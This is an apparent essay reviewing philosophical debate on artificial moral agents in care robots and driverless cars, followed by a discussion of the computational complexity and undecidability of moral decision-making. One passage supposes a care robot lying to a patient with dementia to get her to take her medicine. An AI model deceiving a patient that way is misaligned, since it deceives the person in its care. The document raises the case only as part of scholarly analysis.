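Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents all fail. They use the term for robots that reason about moral situations without human input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. Until someone offers better reasons, they want a moratorium on selling robots as capable of ethical reasoning, though academic research could continue.

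Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer them point by point. They don't want every machine to be a moral agent, but they think some should be. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who often disagree with one another. One of them, Winfield, whose robot kept others out of a hole, doubts that using such machines in the real world is wise. He also called the moratorium premature, because nobody had begun to develop artificial moral agents commercially. That has since changed, but the moratorium would not cover the new products, because a company can sell a household robot whose planner chooses between privacy and safety all day without advertising it as ethical.

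### Trust, misuse and learning about ethics

One of the weaker arguments for giving robots ethics is that people will trust them more. Machine ethicists also say that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to expect robots to be both unpredictable and trusted. Formosa and Ryan concede that ethics could lower trust, because a robot that weighs more considerations is harder to predict and might lie to a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Winfield notes that nobody has run the field trials that would settle the matter. He would like any care robot to be able to explain why it has just done something, and one with ethics to be able to tell an old woman what it would do if she fell.

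Another argument for giving robots moral judgement is that they could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car with a built-in breathalyser that won't start because its owner has been drinking, though she needs to escape a violent partner. It isn't obvious what a moral car should do, since she might kill someone on the road. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary car can't take her danger into account. But a moral car could do so only if it had information about the danger, and any drunk driver could claim to be fleeing. Poulsen would not put moral reasoning into a breathalyser. Moral robots can also be misused. Winfield says in Poulsen and colleagues that making competitive and aggressive versions of his robot took a change of less than one line of code.

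The third argument is that building these machines teaches us about ethics. An early program by the Andersons produced a principle that they say was new. As Sharkey reports it, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision isn't fully autonomous and would either do her any harm or deprive her of a large benefit. Having this written down is useful, but that is an argument only for research, which the moratorium allows anyway.

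### Whether robots will have to judge anyway

Machine ethicists often call artificial moral agents inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work in these places, but they distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. For example, a therapy dog in a nursing home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, reports what it finds to a human operator, who decides what to do.

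The philosopher Fabio Fossa, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, has a good answer, which is that Corti has no moral role because the operator still does the job. If an emergency service replaced its operators with Corti, it would hand over the moral part of their work along with the rest. Designers could make the machine stop whenever a moral question came up, but then it would not be doing the job. A driverless car can't stop and ask in an emergency, because no person could take over in time.

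Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that none of this is inevitable, because people decide whether to put such machines into use and the law could require a human in the loop. As evidence that the pressure was easing, they mention that Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in driverless cars and that forecasters now expected the change to take 30 years. That evidence is now out of date. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review, cite Waymo's driverless cars as machines that already make real-time decisions about people's safety. But Sison and Redín are right about the logic, since Fossa claims only that if we hand over the whole of a job that includes moral decisions, something has to make those decisions.

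A related argument is that robots are becoming too complex for engineers to foresee what they will do, so they need ethics of their own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this is harmless because the program only plays the board game Go. Robbins later called this approach *envelopment*. A dishwasher is enveloped because it works inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink might hit someone. Formosa and Ryan point out that enveloping driverless cars would mean special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Everywhere else, people would still be exposed to human drivers, who may well be more dangerous than driverless cars.

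Envelopment comes in degrees, though. A care robot may have to work in a bathroom with a wet, unpredictable person, but the company can still deny it access to his bank account and limit it to a few rooms. Such restrictions help less as robots become more general. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good has to make its own moral judgements. That seems too strong, since a general-purpose robot could also ask a person, although it would have to do so very often.

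### Whether safety is enough

Some machine ethicists conclude that robots need morals because robots can hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody draws this conclusion about other dangerous machines. A lawnmower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor, and we keep chainsaws out of day-care centres. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. They add that calling a robot moral invites people to believe that it cares about them.

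In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Fossa answers with a case set a hundred years from now. A robot feeds a woman whose illness has left her very weak but clear-headed. When she decides to stop eating and die, the robot carries on feeding her, without hurting her at all. Something has gone badly wrong even though the robot is perfectly safe.

The case shows that a safe robot isn't always good enough. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't quite claim otherwise, since they say that ethics is more than safety. But the case doesn't show that the robot should judge whether she may die, because its designers could have it stop and call a nurse when she refuses food. Both sides tend to write as if the choice were between safe robots and moral ones, which leaves out value-informed design. The omission is odd because van Wynsberghe's own work on care robots is a leading example of such design.

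Formosa and Ryan list three kinds of situation in which they think safety is too little:

- The robot will allow harm if it does nothing. A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't pull you out either.
- It can't protect everyone, as when a car must hit one person or another, or a triage robot runs short of medicine.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her tablets.

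They add a condition, that passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or for some other reason inappropriate.

In most of these situations people can settle the answer beforehand. Rescue can be a design requirement, and a hospital can decide its triage policy before the robot hands out any doses. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the law should settle what a car does in an unavoidable crash, so that the car only has to work out the facts. Formosa and Ryan themselves describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They class it as a simple moral agent because it applies a utilitarian principle. But the people who chose that principle made the moral decision, so part of the dispute is about what to call such a car.

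Sison and Redín add that the second and third kinds of situation arise only if people choose to leave the robot unsupervised. They are right, but hardly anyone will supervise a home robot at three in the morning. Suppose an old man has fallen in the bathroom, is bleeding a little, and tells the robot not to call anyone. The robot's designers can write rules for falls and refusals, but they can't anticipate every combination of bleeding, confusion and embarrassment. Nor can the robot leave the decision to a nurse without making the call he has forbidden. Formosa and Ryan's argument depends on cases like this one, which are rarer than their three headings suggest.

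Poulsen would put safety first and let the robot make moral choices only where safety allows. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control if he is about to hit something. This works well for wheelchairs, but if "safety" includes keeping a patient alive, the same ordering would have Fossa's robot go on feeding the woman. An absolute rule against hurting people has a similar problem. In the Andersons' example, a robot minding a young child might be right to push him over to stop him running in front of a car.

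Ben Byford, a technologist who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, thinks the dispute is about words, since the outcome may be the same whether we call a feature ethical or safe. He is mostly right where engineers are concerned, but the word matters to buyers, because a daughter who reads that a robot is "ethical" may leave her mother alone with it for longer than if it were labelled "safe".

### Whether a robot could judge better than a person

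The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. A robot doesn't get tired and has no relatives to favour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling a robot's moral judgement better requires a standard of moral truth, that emotions may be a necessary part of good judgement, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them.

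The first objection is too demanding, since nobody needs a theory of moral truth to see that a nurse who gives the last dose to her cousin has judged badly. The third objection is reasonable, but neither side offers evidence about robots. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Erica Neely says she does not use a calculator for all her arithmetic, and she similarly expects people to keep making some moral decisions themselves.

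Formosa and Ryan give a more specific example of a machine that might do better than a person. A driver has a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which will kill him, and hitting a child. He will act on instinct, whereas a car's computer might have time to weigh moral considerations. But the computer's speed mainly helps it establish facts, such as how far away the tree is. People can think about the moral question for months before the car leaves the factory, so the shortage of time on the road is a reason to settle that question in advance.

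### Whether morality fits into rules

So far both sides have mostly assumed that a robot could make moral judgements if we let it. Four arguments are meant to show that it could not. It helps to ask whether each argument applies to models that learn from examples as well as to programs that follow written rules, and whether it shows that the robot would act wrongly or only that it would deserve no credit for acting well.

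The first argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can write down good moral judgement as a set of rules.
2. A machine can only follow rules.
3. Therefore no machine can have good moral judgement.

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) uses an argument of this kind against autonomous weapons. The first premise is plausible, because even when people write a moral rule down, applying it takes judgement. Sharkey repeats an example from the rules for soldiers in Kosovo, which allowed minimum force against someone about to commit an unlawful act that endangered life, if nothing else would prevent it. A soldier applying this rule still has to guess what the other person intends.

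The second premise uses "rules" in a different sense from the first. A learned model follows instructions, as any computer program does, but these are instructions for doing arithmetic, not moral rules that somebody wrote. Formosa and Ryan point out that we also struggle to write down how to play Go like an expert, yet programs have learned to play that well. The argument therefore counts against the Andersons' medication rule and JEEVES's five delivery rules, but not against a vision-language model.

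Sison and Redín reply that moral reasoning isn't like a board game, partly because winning is a goal outside the player, whereas the goal of ethics is to be a good person. A more practical difference is that a game has a result. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times and learn from who won, but a care robot gets no score for an evening with Emma, so it has to learn from people's judgements, including their mistakes and prejudices. This makes learning harder but not impossible.

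The argument does show that a robot running a rule-based program will sometimes act wrongly, because it will meet cases that its programmers didn't foresee. How often this happens depends on how varied its work is. A reminder robot with three duties may hardly ever meet such a case, while a robot nanny might meet several in a morning.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second objection, which would hold even if a machine always chose correctly. They argue that acting morally means acting for the right reasons, and that a machine doesn't act for reasons at all. Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, borrows an illustration from the computer ethicists Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller. Someone who holds a door open for a person carrying a package deserves some praise, but an automatic door that opens for the same person does not.

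The person with the package gets through in both cases, though. The example shows that the door has earned no credit, but few people who need help with a bath will mind whether the robot has earned any. People may mind more in other situations, such as when a machine can kill. One could reasonably think that being killed by something that cannot grasp the value of a life is a further wrong, an argument that unsurprisingly comes from the literature on weapons.

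Reasons also help predict behaviour. A carer who is gentle only because the daughter is watching will be rough when the daughter goes home. A learned model can have a similar fault without any motives. Suppose that in all its training examples, people who wanted privacy closed the bathroom door. The model may have learned only to stay out of rooms with closed doors. It would then walk in on a man who left his door open, even though it had done the right thing in every test. So this version of the argument does show that a robot may act wrongly, and it applies more to learned models than to rule-based programs, whose rules an engineer can read.

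Sison and Redín make a related point about freedom. They say a machine can choose the means to a goal, but people always set the goal. It is hard to see why this should make the machine's choices bad, since a night nurse doesn't set the hospital's goals either. However, she can refuse an order she finds cruel, and a robot that can't refuse will carry out cruel orders. Engineers can build in some refusals, as the teams in the roboethics competition did, but only for orders they thought of or ones that a model classifies as cruel.

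### Having something at stake

Sharkey's main doubt about moral machines is based on biology. She follows the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the way mammals look after their own bodies and extend this care to their young, with the help of hormones such as oxytocin. Other animals also have something like a sense of justice. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys stopped cooperating when they saw another monkey get a better treat for the same work. A robot has no such basis for morality, because it doesn't care about itself and feels no pain when someone removes one of its wheels.

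Even if all of this is true, Churchland's account of how morality arose in animals leaves open whether anything else could produce good moral choices. Sharkey admits that this possibility is difficult to rule out.

A more direct version of the argument is that moral judgement requires feeling at the time of judging. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. People often cite psychopaths, who lack empathy and behave badly, as evidence that empathy is necessary. But as Sharkey reports, the philosopher Jesse Prinz notes that psychopaths also feel little guilt and don't much mind punishment, so their behaviour isn't evidence about empathy in particular. Prinz thinks empathy is biased and unnecessary, but that moral judgement needs emotions of some kind.

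Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, make what seems the best reply. We want people to feel others' pain because we expect that feeling to make them cause less pain. The feeling hasn't helped if someone has it and acts cruelly anyway. If a robot reduces people's pain by paying careful attention to their state, few people would insist that it had acted badly. The Andersons similarly want a robot to recognise feelings without having any.

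The objection that machines lack feeling applies equally to learned models and rule-based programs, assuming that neither feels anything. Researchers can test whether this lack of feeling leads to wrong actions. A robot or a tired nurse might fail to notice that a man who jokes while being undressed is embarrassed.

Formosa and Ryan mention attempts to give robots a substitute for guilt, such as a number that rises when the robot causes harm and makes it more cautious. Sison and Redín struggle to see how guilt could work in an agent that doesn't experience it. Such a robot certainly doesn't feel what people call guilt, but a robot that becomes more careful after hurting someone is better than one that doesn't.

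Some people want to be cared about, not only looked after, and a robot without feelings can't give them that, however well it behaves. Machine ethicists disagree about whether care robots should imitate feelings. In Poulsen and colleagues, Rosas would allow it, and doesn't count it as deception if the robot really follows ethical principles. The Andersons think it wrong to make vulnerable people believe that a robot has feelings for them. The Andersons seem to be right, because a person who believed the robot would be mistaken about whether anyone loves her, and the robot's ethical principles wouldn't correct that mistake.

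### Someone to hold responsible

The last argument is that moral decisions need someone to answer for them:

1. Somebody must be responsible when a moral decision does harm.
2. A robot can't be, because we can't meaningfully punish it.
3. Its makers and owners can't be either, because they could not predict what it would do.
4. Therefore nobody would be responsible, and robots should not make such decisions.

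Sharkey would reject the third premise, even though she agrees with the conclusion. People designed the robot, trained it and decided to deploy it, so they stay responsible even if its choices surprise them. Formosa and Ryan compare this to a dog owner's responsibility for a bite the owner didn't control. They also mention a proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance scheme for everyone who uses a driverless car. It would pay the victims, although some people would still want an individual punished.

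Reiter and colleagues set out four options for who should be responsible for damage: the developers, the owner who chose to use the robot, nobody, or the state, which would pay out of a tax on the machines. They worry that it would be unfair to blame developers for a crash that no design could have avoided. This is less of a worry in care, where the usual accident is a fall that a better robot or a second carer would have prevented. Holding nobody liable is the worst option for someone who has broken a hip in such a fall. The care company seems the natural one to pay, because it chose the robot and saves wages by using it. It can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was at fault.

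Some people want to blame the robot too. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot should be able to respond to human blame, because it will make mistakes and has to improve. Malle and Scheutz say much the same about robots in general. Blame is a sensible way to correct a robot, but the robot still can't compensate a person it injures. Reiter and colleagues cite evidence that when people think an AI system did harm on purpose, they often blame it as well as the company. Reiter and colleagues warn that organisations could exploit this by using the machine as a "moral buffer".

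A robot could leave nobody answerable for its choices even if it never did anything wrong. This objection is stronger against learned models. An investigator can trace a bad decision by the Andersons' robot to a line of its rule, but a learned model may have no such line. A hospital can reduce the problem by naming a person who approves the robot before it is used with patients and who can withdraw it.

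### Sharkey's recommendation

Given the state of the technology, Sharkey considers whether to keep trying to build ethical robots or to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. She prefers the second option, but accepts that the first would teach us something.

In Sharkey's account, a situation calls for a moral decision when it is ambiguous, meaning that it requires an understanding of the social context and has no single correct answer. By this test, cash machines and aeroplane autopilots make no moral decisions. A robot teacher makes one when it decides whether to punish a child, as does a robot carer deciding whether to pass on personal information, or a robot bartender deciding whom to stop serving.

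In 2017 she wrote that there were no convincing examples of robots with a general understanding of right and wrong, and that robots could not follow ordinary speech well enough to take instructions. Language models can now follow such instructions, and they discuss right and wrong fluently. They have not yet been shown to act reliably on what they say about it in household scenes, so her caution still has a basis, though a different one.

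Taken strictly, her recommendation would rule out nearly all care robots. Emma's robot must either fetch the gin or not, and washing a man raises many small questions about his privacy. But the recommendation is aimed at robots that make moral decisions themselves. If Emma sets a limit while sober, or a patient decides in advance what the nurse may know, the robot can carry out that decision without making one. Designers would then have to identify the moral decisions in a job, settle as many as possible beforehand, and leave the rest to a person. This still doesn't settle what the robot should do when a man is on the bathroom floor and won't let it call anyone.

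Wendell Wallach, a machine ethicist, would test moral robots to find their limits. Sharkey is unconvinced, because developers want to display their robots' strengths, and because nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny to find out that it is bad for them. She is right about the nanny, but her objection about developers is a reason to have someone else run the tests.

### Five parts of moral competence

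Malle and Scheutz take the opposite approach. They set aside whether a robot could be a moral agent, which they think runs together several separate questions, and ask what abilities people expect of one another in moral life. They list five:

- *A system of norms*, which tells the robot what applies where. Being undressed is normal in a bathroom and not in a corridor. People constantly update these norms and rank them differently in different places.
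- *A moral vocabulary*, with words for norms ("fairness"), for breaking them ("steal") and for responding ("forgive").
- *Moral cognition*, which is noticing that someone has broken a norm and judging how much blame they deserve.
- *Moral decision and action*, which is using norms to choose one's own actions.
- *Moral communication*, such as criticising, explaining and apologising.

To show what the third involves, Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who took a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people think she did it on purpose. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears, because her need was her reason for taking it. If they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, it looks like an accident. A robot that judges her has to revise its judgement in the same way.

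How a robot delivers a moral judgement also matters. If it says flatly that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face, it may upset people even though they agree.

The list is useful because an agent can have some of these abilities without the others, and engineers can test each one separately. Malle and Scheutz point out that young children notice when others break rules long before they can follow the rules themselves. The household models that Han and colleagues tested had a similar gap between labelling actions correctly and choosing the right ones, so a company that tested only their vocabulary and judgements would have passed them.

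The paper also acknowledges a weakness in its list, which describes what people expect and doesn't claim to define true moral competence. It predicts that people will treat a robot as a moral agent once it seems to have norms and any one of the other four abilities. A talking robot could meet that standard with good manners and a large vocabulary, which is the kind of illusion Sharkey worries about.

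### Whose answer about the fourth glass

Even if a robot could judge competently, somebody would still have to decide whose morality it should use. Some critics think the lack of universal agreement in ethics is reason enough to abandon the project. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about a good deal, for example that killing for fun is wrong, and that they make moral decisions every day without settling the rest. Both points are fair, but a company that ships one model to a million homes would repeat the same mistake in all of them, and so affect far more people than one person who decides badly.

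Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use a test case much like Emma's, in which an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They doubt anyone can say clearly what a good robot would do, and the replies somewhat support them because they give different answers. Formosa and Ryan think a relative should usually bring the wine, depending on how drunk the person is, because we don't normally force good health on people. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Poulsen would always put wellbeing ahead of pleasure. The Andersons would follow the doctor's instructions. If she has asked the robot to contact her about heavy drinking, it should do so and not fetch the glass.

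Neely says that whether a robot should bring someone wine depends on what the robot is for. A grabber for high shelves works the same way on a sock as on a syringe of heroin, and a robot that merely extends its owner's reach should bring the wine. A care robot should probably refuse if the person agreed to have it look after her health. But Neely adds that patients may refuse treatment, and that someone who is dying might as well enjoy the wine. Her answer is the most helpful because a company can act on it, by making clear what the robot is for before anyone buys it.

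The Andersons' rule that a machine should not decide where ethicists disagree is a good one most of the time, but it doesn't cover what a robot should do while it waits for someone to answer the phone. It also leaves ethicists to decide what counts as agreement, and they are not representative of the people in care homes.

Reiter and colleagues are concerned about *normative lock-in*. Human morality changes through argument and experience, and a machine might fix today's views, including the priorities of large technology companies, in place for generations. They suggest workshops with ethicists, engineers and policymakers, and independent bodies to oversee the machines. The workshops should include the people the robots will look after. Reiter and colleagues think such machines may be best as aids to human moral reasoning, rather than as agents that decide alone. Their review is small and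 had a single reviewer. It covers ten recent papers, of which one argues for artificial moral agents, two argue against them, and seven take neither side.

With learned models, sudden changes in a robot's values may be a more immediate problem than lock-in. A manufacturer can replace the model overnight, and the new one may rank values differently. A robot that has always let a woman decide about the fourth glass could refuse it one evening, although neither she nor her doctor has changed anything.

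## What computation theory says about calculating the right action

Even if everyone agreed on whose morality a care robot should follow, and the robot understood it perfectly, it would still have to work out which action is right under that morality. Some calculations take longer than anyone can wait, and some problems have no method for solving them. Unlike the objections about reasons, feelings and responsibility, arguments from these limits rest on theorems. The theorems are sound, but people often draw conclusions from them that they don't prove.

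### Twenty things a robot could do

Suppose a robot cares for an old man who has slept badly and whose daughter is coming at noon. It can do any combination of 20 actions, such as opening the curtains, running a bath, making tea or ringing the nurse. Suppose it can also predict perfectly how good the morning would be under any one combination, and that each prediction takes one millisecond.

The robot can include or leave out each of the 20 actions, which gives 2²⁰ selections, or 1,048,575 without the one in which it does nothing. Checking them all takes about 17 minutes, which is acceptable if he is still asleep. But each extra action doubles the number of selections, so checking them for 40 actions would take about 35 years.

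Order matters too, since tea before a bath differs from tea after it. Ten actions make only 1,023 selections, which take a second to check, but 9,864,100 sequences, which take nearly three hours. With 20 actions, checking the sequences would take about 210 million years.

A faster computer helps less than one might expect. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines someone at a salad bar who can judge the taste of a billion combinations a second. With 50 ingredients, finding the best salad takes 13 days. With 60, it takes 37 years, which Stenseke misstates as 37 billion.

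Shortcuts depend on a pattern in how the actions' values combine. If each action, such as making tea, adds the same amount of value to the morning whatever else happens, the robot can check the 20 actions one at a time and do all those that help. Values often don't add up like this. Stenseke's example is sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, which are delicious separately but disgusting together.

At the other extreme, the values of the selections follow no pattern. The robot then has to check every selection, and no mathematical discovery will change that. Any selection it skips might be the best or the worst, and the values of the others can't show which.

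Real mornings fall somewhere in between. Suppose actions affect one another only in pairs. For 40 actions, 820 numbers then describe everything, 40 for the single actions and 780 for the pairs. The robot can analyse these numbers instead of trying selections one by one, so the argument about the skipped selection no longer applies. But no known method always finds the best selection quickly.

### Tractable, NP-hard and undecidable

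Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the number of steps needed grows with the size of the problem, n. They count steps rather than seconds because a computer from the 1960s and a new one take the same number of steps to run the same method.

A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, n, such as n² or n³. This is a rough standard, because a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps meets it but is useless in practice, and a method that takes 2ⁿ steps fails it even though it needs only 16 steps when n is 4.

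*P* is the class of tractable yes-or-no questions. *NP* is the class of those for which one can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". When actions interact in pairs, "Is there a selection worth at least 50 points?" is in NP, because anyone who has such a selection can add up its numbers. Choosing the best selection under pairwise effects is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP.

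The problem is intractable if P and NP are different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the usual reasons for this belief. Many people have looked for a fast method for an NP-hard problem without finding one, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The post says that neither reason is a proof.

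A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, no matter how fast the computer is or how long it runs.

### Outcomes, rules and virtues

Stenseke asks how hard it would be for a machine to do exactly what each of the main families of moral theory demands. He assumes throughout that P and NP differ.

A machine that judges actions by their outcomes has the worst of it:

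| What the machine must find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The best single action out of n | About n steps |
| The best plan of one or two actions | About n² steps |
| The best selection of any size | About 2ⁿ steps |
| The best sequence of any length | More than n! steps |
| Exact probabilities in any network of causes | NP-hard |
| The best policy for a limited period, when it can observe only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete |
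| The best policy with no end date, when it can observe only part of the situation | Undecidable |

(PSPACE is the class of questions that a machine can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe that its hardest members, the PSPACE-complete ones, are harder than anything in NP.)

The first four rows assume the perfect forecast. A real robot has to predict, and the difficulty depends on how the causes are connected. If a bad night leads to a missed breakfast, which leads to dizziness and then to a fall, the robot can work through the chain one step at a time. If everything affects everything else, exact prediction becomes NP-hard, and so does approximation with a guaranteed error bound.

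Stenseke gives the everyday example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. While a babysitter attends to one child, the others misbehave unobserved. Deciding which child to watch next, so as to minimise the misbehaviour, is PSPACE-hard, and finding a guaranteed approximation is just as hard. A robot caring for a ward of patients whose conditions change while it is elsewhere has much the same problem.

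Following rules can take less computation than weighing consequences. In a study by Lindner and colleagues, cited by Stenseke, checking whether a plan of action breaks a duty took time proportional to the plan's length, while judging it by utilitarian standards was PSPACE-complete. A machine with a complete table of situations and correct responses only has to look up the answer, but somebody has to fill in the table, and the robot has to recognise which situation it is in. Applying "Do not harm others" is fairly simple for a car, which mostly has to avoid hitting people, and very hard for a robot in a classroom.

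In its simplest form, the golden rule has a robot (or person) check each possible action against its own preferences. This is quick but gives bad results, since a judge who does not want to go to prison could never send anyone there. The obvious fix is to use the preferences of everyone affected. Stenseke calculates that two actions, five preferences and eight billion people would require 80 billion checks. A computer could do those in a couple of minutes, but someone would first have to find out what all eight billion people prefer.

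Finding a set of rules that is best for everyone, and that nobody would gain by breaking, is harder still. In general it is NP-hard, even to approximate. Limited computing power can help people cooperate. Two players who know they will meet exactly 100 times have a reason to cheat in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Players whose memories are too small to count to 100 can't follow this reasoning, so cooperation between them can be stable. Stenseke suggests moral rules may work best as shortcuts for creatures who cannot calculate much.

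He treats virtue ethics as learning from experience, where examples are the scarce resource. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, giving 1,048,576 possible situations. If the right responses follow no pattern, a robot that has learned half of them knows no more about the other half than when it started. Morality surely has some pattern, or nobody could learn it. But no learner can be sure that its examples were typical, and a robot trained in unusual households may learn the wrong pattern.

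Stenseke therefore concludes "firmly" that perfect moral machines are impossible. He is right if "perfect" means finding the exact best answer to every problem of these kinds, but it is less clear whether anyone should want that. Someone might reply that we are morally required only to do something permissible, not the best thing possible. Stenseke answers that we would then have to say how far below the best is still permissible. That is fair, but people draw such lines all the time. As he notes, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered utilitarianism as a standard for judging decisions, not as a strict procedure for making them. An action can meet that standard even if nobody could have calculated that it would.

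### What changed in October 2026

Even if P and NP differ, it does not follow that NP-hard problems take exponential time, because some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. For example, 2 to the power of √n eventually outgrows every polynomial, but it grows more slowly than 2ⁿ or even 1.01ⁿ. The claim that NP-hard problems take exponential time is common, and Stenseke comes close to it when he writes that the running time of intractable problems grows exponentially or worse.

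The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "Either there is a bath, or there is no visitor, or the nurse comes." 3-SAT is NP-hard, and the hypothesis is that, for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

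AI models refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method, for a list of m conditions, takes a number of steps of the order of

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O's stand for constant factors. The second exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time grows more slowly than an exponential, though still far faster than any polynomial. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a similar method on 16 October without human input. A computer has checked the proofs of both results.

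So nobody can now argue that a robot would need exponential time to solve a moral problem just because the problem is NP-hard. 3-SAT is also NP-hard and doesn't need exponential time. But the refutation does not make moral problems easy. P versus NP is still open, and the new method does not carry over to every problem in NP. Computational Complexity gives the example of Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The best method for it still takes roughly 2 to the power of n/2 steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Stenseke uses Subset Sum to explain why the perfect salad is hard.

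OpenAI's method would make no practical difference to a robot. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a problem must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, more than any computer could store, before the method does anything other than try every possibility. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the search methods in today's practical solvers.

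In the same post he writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P to equal NP. This seems a bigger difficulty for Stenseke than the refutation. Hardness results concern the worst cases, and existing programs handle many ordinary cases of NP-hard problems. Knowing that a robot's planning problem is NP-hard therefore gives little idea of how well the robot will do in everyday situations.

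Most of Stenseke's results are unaffected. The argument that a robot must check every selection when there is no pattern relies on neither hypothesis, and the undecidable problem in the table is still undecidable. He also cites a proof that coordinating several agents, each of which sees only part of the situation, is at least as hard as any problem in the class NEXP. Mathematicians have proved that the hardest problems in that class are intractable, so this coordination problem would be intractable even if P equaled NP. The NP-hard results still depend on the belief that P and NP differ.

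That belief is probably a little less secure than it was. People also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly because many had tried and failed to refute it, until an AI model did. But when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in early October, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) judged that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to being resolved. Fortnow still thinks that resolving it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

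### A right answer that no program can always find

Undecidability gives a stronger kind of limit. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) build up to it through four dilemmas about a runaway trolley.

In the first case, the trolley will hit either children or workmen, and no choice is plainly right. In the second, a notorious villain stands at the switch, ready to send the trolley towards the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. Shooting is wrong because she is about to repent, but you can't foresee that. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, but it has rusted solid. Shooting is wrong here too, but you don't know that the lever is stuck.

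In the fourth dilemma, none of these excuses applies. The villain, who may have reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch. She hands over all the code for inspection and promises that it always runs quickly. A robot must release her and let her install the switch if no possible signal would make the software send a train towards the workmen, and otherwise keep her in custody. The code completely determines the one right answer, but Englert and colleagues prove that no robot can find it in every case.

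The proof starts from Alan Turing's *halting problem*: given a program and an input, will the program eventually finish, or will it run for ever? Suppose that somebody had written a program, Checker, that always answered this correctly. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which works as follows:

- It takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text as input.
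- If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
- If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

Contrary can be run on its own text. If it finishes, Checker must have returned yes, but then Contrary loops for ever. If it never finishes, Checker must have returned no, but then Contrary stops. Both cases are contradictory, so Checker cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues then show that a robot which could always judge the switch software would give us Checker. Take any program B and any input y. Write switch software that does the following when it receives a signal of length n:

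1. It runs B on y for n steps.
2. If B finishes within those steps, it sends the train towards the workmen.
3. Otherwise it stops and does no harm.

This software always stops after a time roughly proportional to n, so the engineer has kept her promise about speed. A long enough signal will cause a crash if and only if B eventually finishes on y. A robot that could decide whether the software is safe could therefore also decide whether B finishes. No machine can do that for every B and y, so no robot can judge all switch software correctly.

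The robot can test signals one by one, starting with the shortest, and will eventually find the fatal signal if the software is malicious. But if the software is harmless, the robot may keep testing forever while an innocent woman remains in a cell.

The theorem is about machines with unlimited memory. A real switch controller has finite memory and so a finite number of states, and in principle one could go through them all. But a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is far too many to go through in practice.

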